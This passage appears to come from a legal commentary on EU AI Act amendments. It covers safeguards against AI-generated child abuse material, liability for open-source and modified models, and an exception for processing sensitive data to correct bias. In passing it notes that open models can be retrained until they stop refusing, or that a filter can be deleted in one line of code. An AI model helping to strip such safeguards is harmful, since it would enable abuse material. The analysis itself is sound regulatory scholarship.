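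Recital 12 explains how to judge the safeguards, which can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive users. They must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. The generator's provider may have complied if it had good filters and quickly closed the gap, but a provider that ignored reports would have a much weaker case.

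Both the Council and Parliament had asked for "effective" measures. The final wording is more lenient, because a provider can still defend its precautions as sensible after someone has defeated them. But the article still requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce". Courts will probably read the two together and not require safeguards to work every time. Because of the reference to the state of the art, a filter that is adequate today may not be in two years.

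Recital 12 requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example without exempting them. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can change the filter and block abusive accounts, but one that lets people download the generator can only publish a corrected version. Precautions before release therefore matter more for downloadable generators, particularly precautions that are hard to undo, such as removing sexual images from the training data.

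The law does not define "significant technical modification", a phrase whose meaning matters greatly for open releases. People with some technical skill can train an open model further until it no longer refuses requests. If this counts as a significant modification, the original provider is not responsible for what the altered version can do, although anyone who offers that version as a system may be. If it does not count, few open image generators could have adequate safeguards. Deliberate retraining seems more likely than not to count, but switching off a safety filter by deleting one line of code seems less likely to.

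Both bans cover systems, so publishing only a model's weights does not fall under them directly. The company that builds an app on the model is responsible, even though the test considers the system's "training" and "architecture", which are mostly the model developer's work. The app company can add filters but cannot clean the data the developer has already used to train the model. It will also get little help from Article 25(4), because an ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system. Its best protection is to choose a model with strong built-in safeguards.

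A developer that tests its safeguards against child abuse material may end up generating some. Recital 13 lists such tests among the legitimate activities that the ban should not prevent. But the exception applies only where national law provides a "without right" defence, so whether a developer can rely on it depends on the law of the country where it runs the tests.

People and companies that use a system break the bans only if they use it for the purpose of producing the material. Under the final law, the bans apply from 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Council had wanted.

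### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Under EU data protection law, companies may not process data on matters such as health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This can make bias hard to find. For example, a developer that doesn't know which speakers have a speech disorder cannot easily tell whether its voice model recognises their speech less accurately.

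Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act contained an exception for this purpose, but only for providers of high-risk systems and only where the processing was "strictly necessary". The European Commission proposed replacing it with Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and of models. The Commission also wanted to lower the test to "necessary".

Parliament and the Council accepted the wider scope but restored the strict test for high-risk systems. For other systems and for models, the working document shows that Parliament would have accepted "necessary", but the Council insisted on "strictly necessary", and its wording became law.

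Article 4a names models directly, so a developer can rely on it without offering any system. The bias must be likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers).
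- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The developer of the voice model could use recordings from people with speech disorders if artificial recordings did not reproduce their speech well enough. It could compare the model's error rates across speakers and try to reduce the gap, but it could not keep the recordings to improve the model in general.

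The ban on sharing the data could make independent checks harder, because the developer could not rely on Article 4a to send the recordings to an outside laboratory, even one better at finding bias. Large models can also memorise parts of their training data, so a developer that trains on sensitive records to correct bias may leave traces of them in the model after deleting the files as required. This risk is lower if the developer uses the records only to measure bias.

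Article 4a removes one legal obstacle for general-purpose model developers that want to look for bias, but it does not require any developer to do so.
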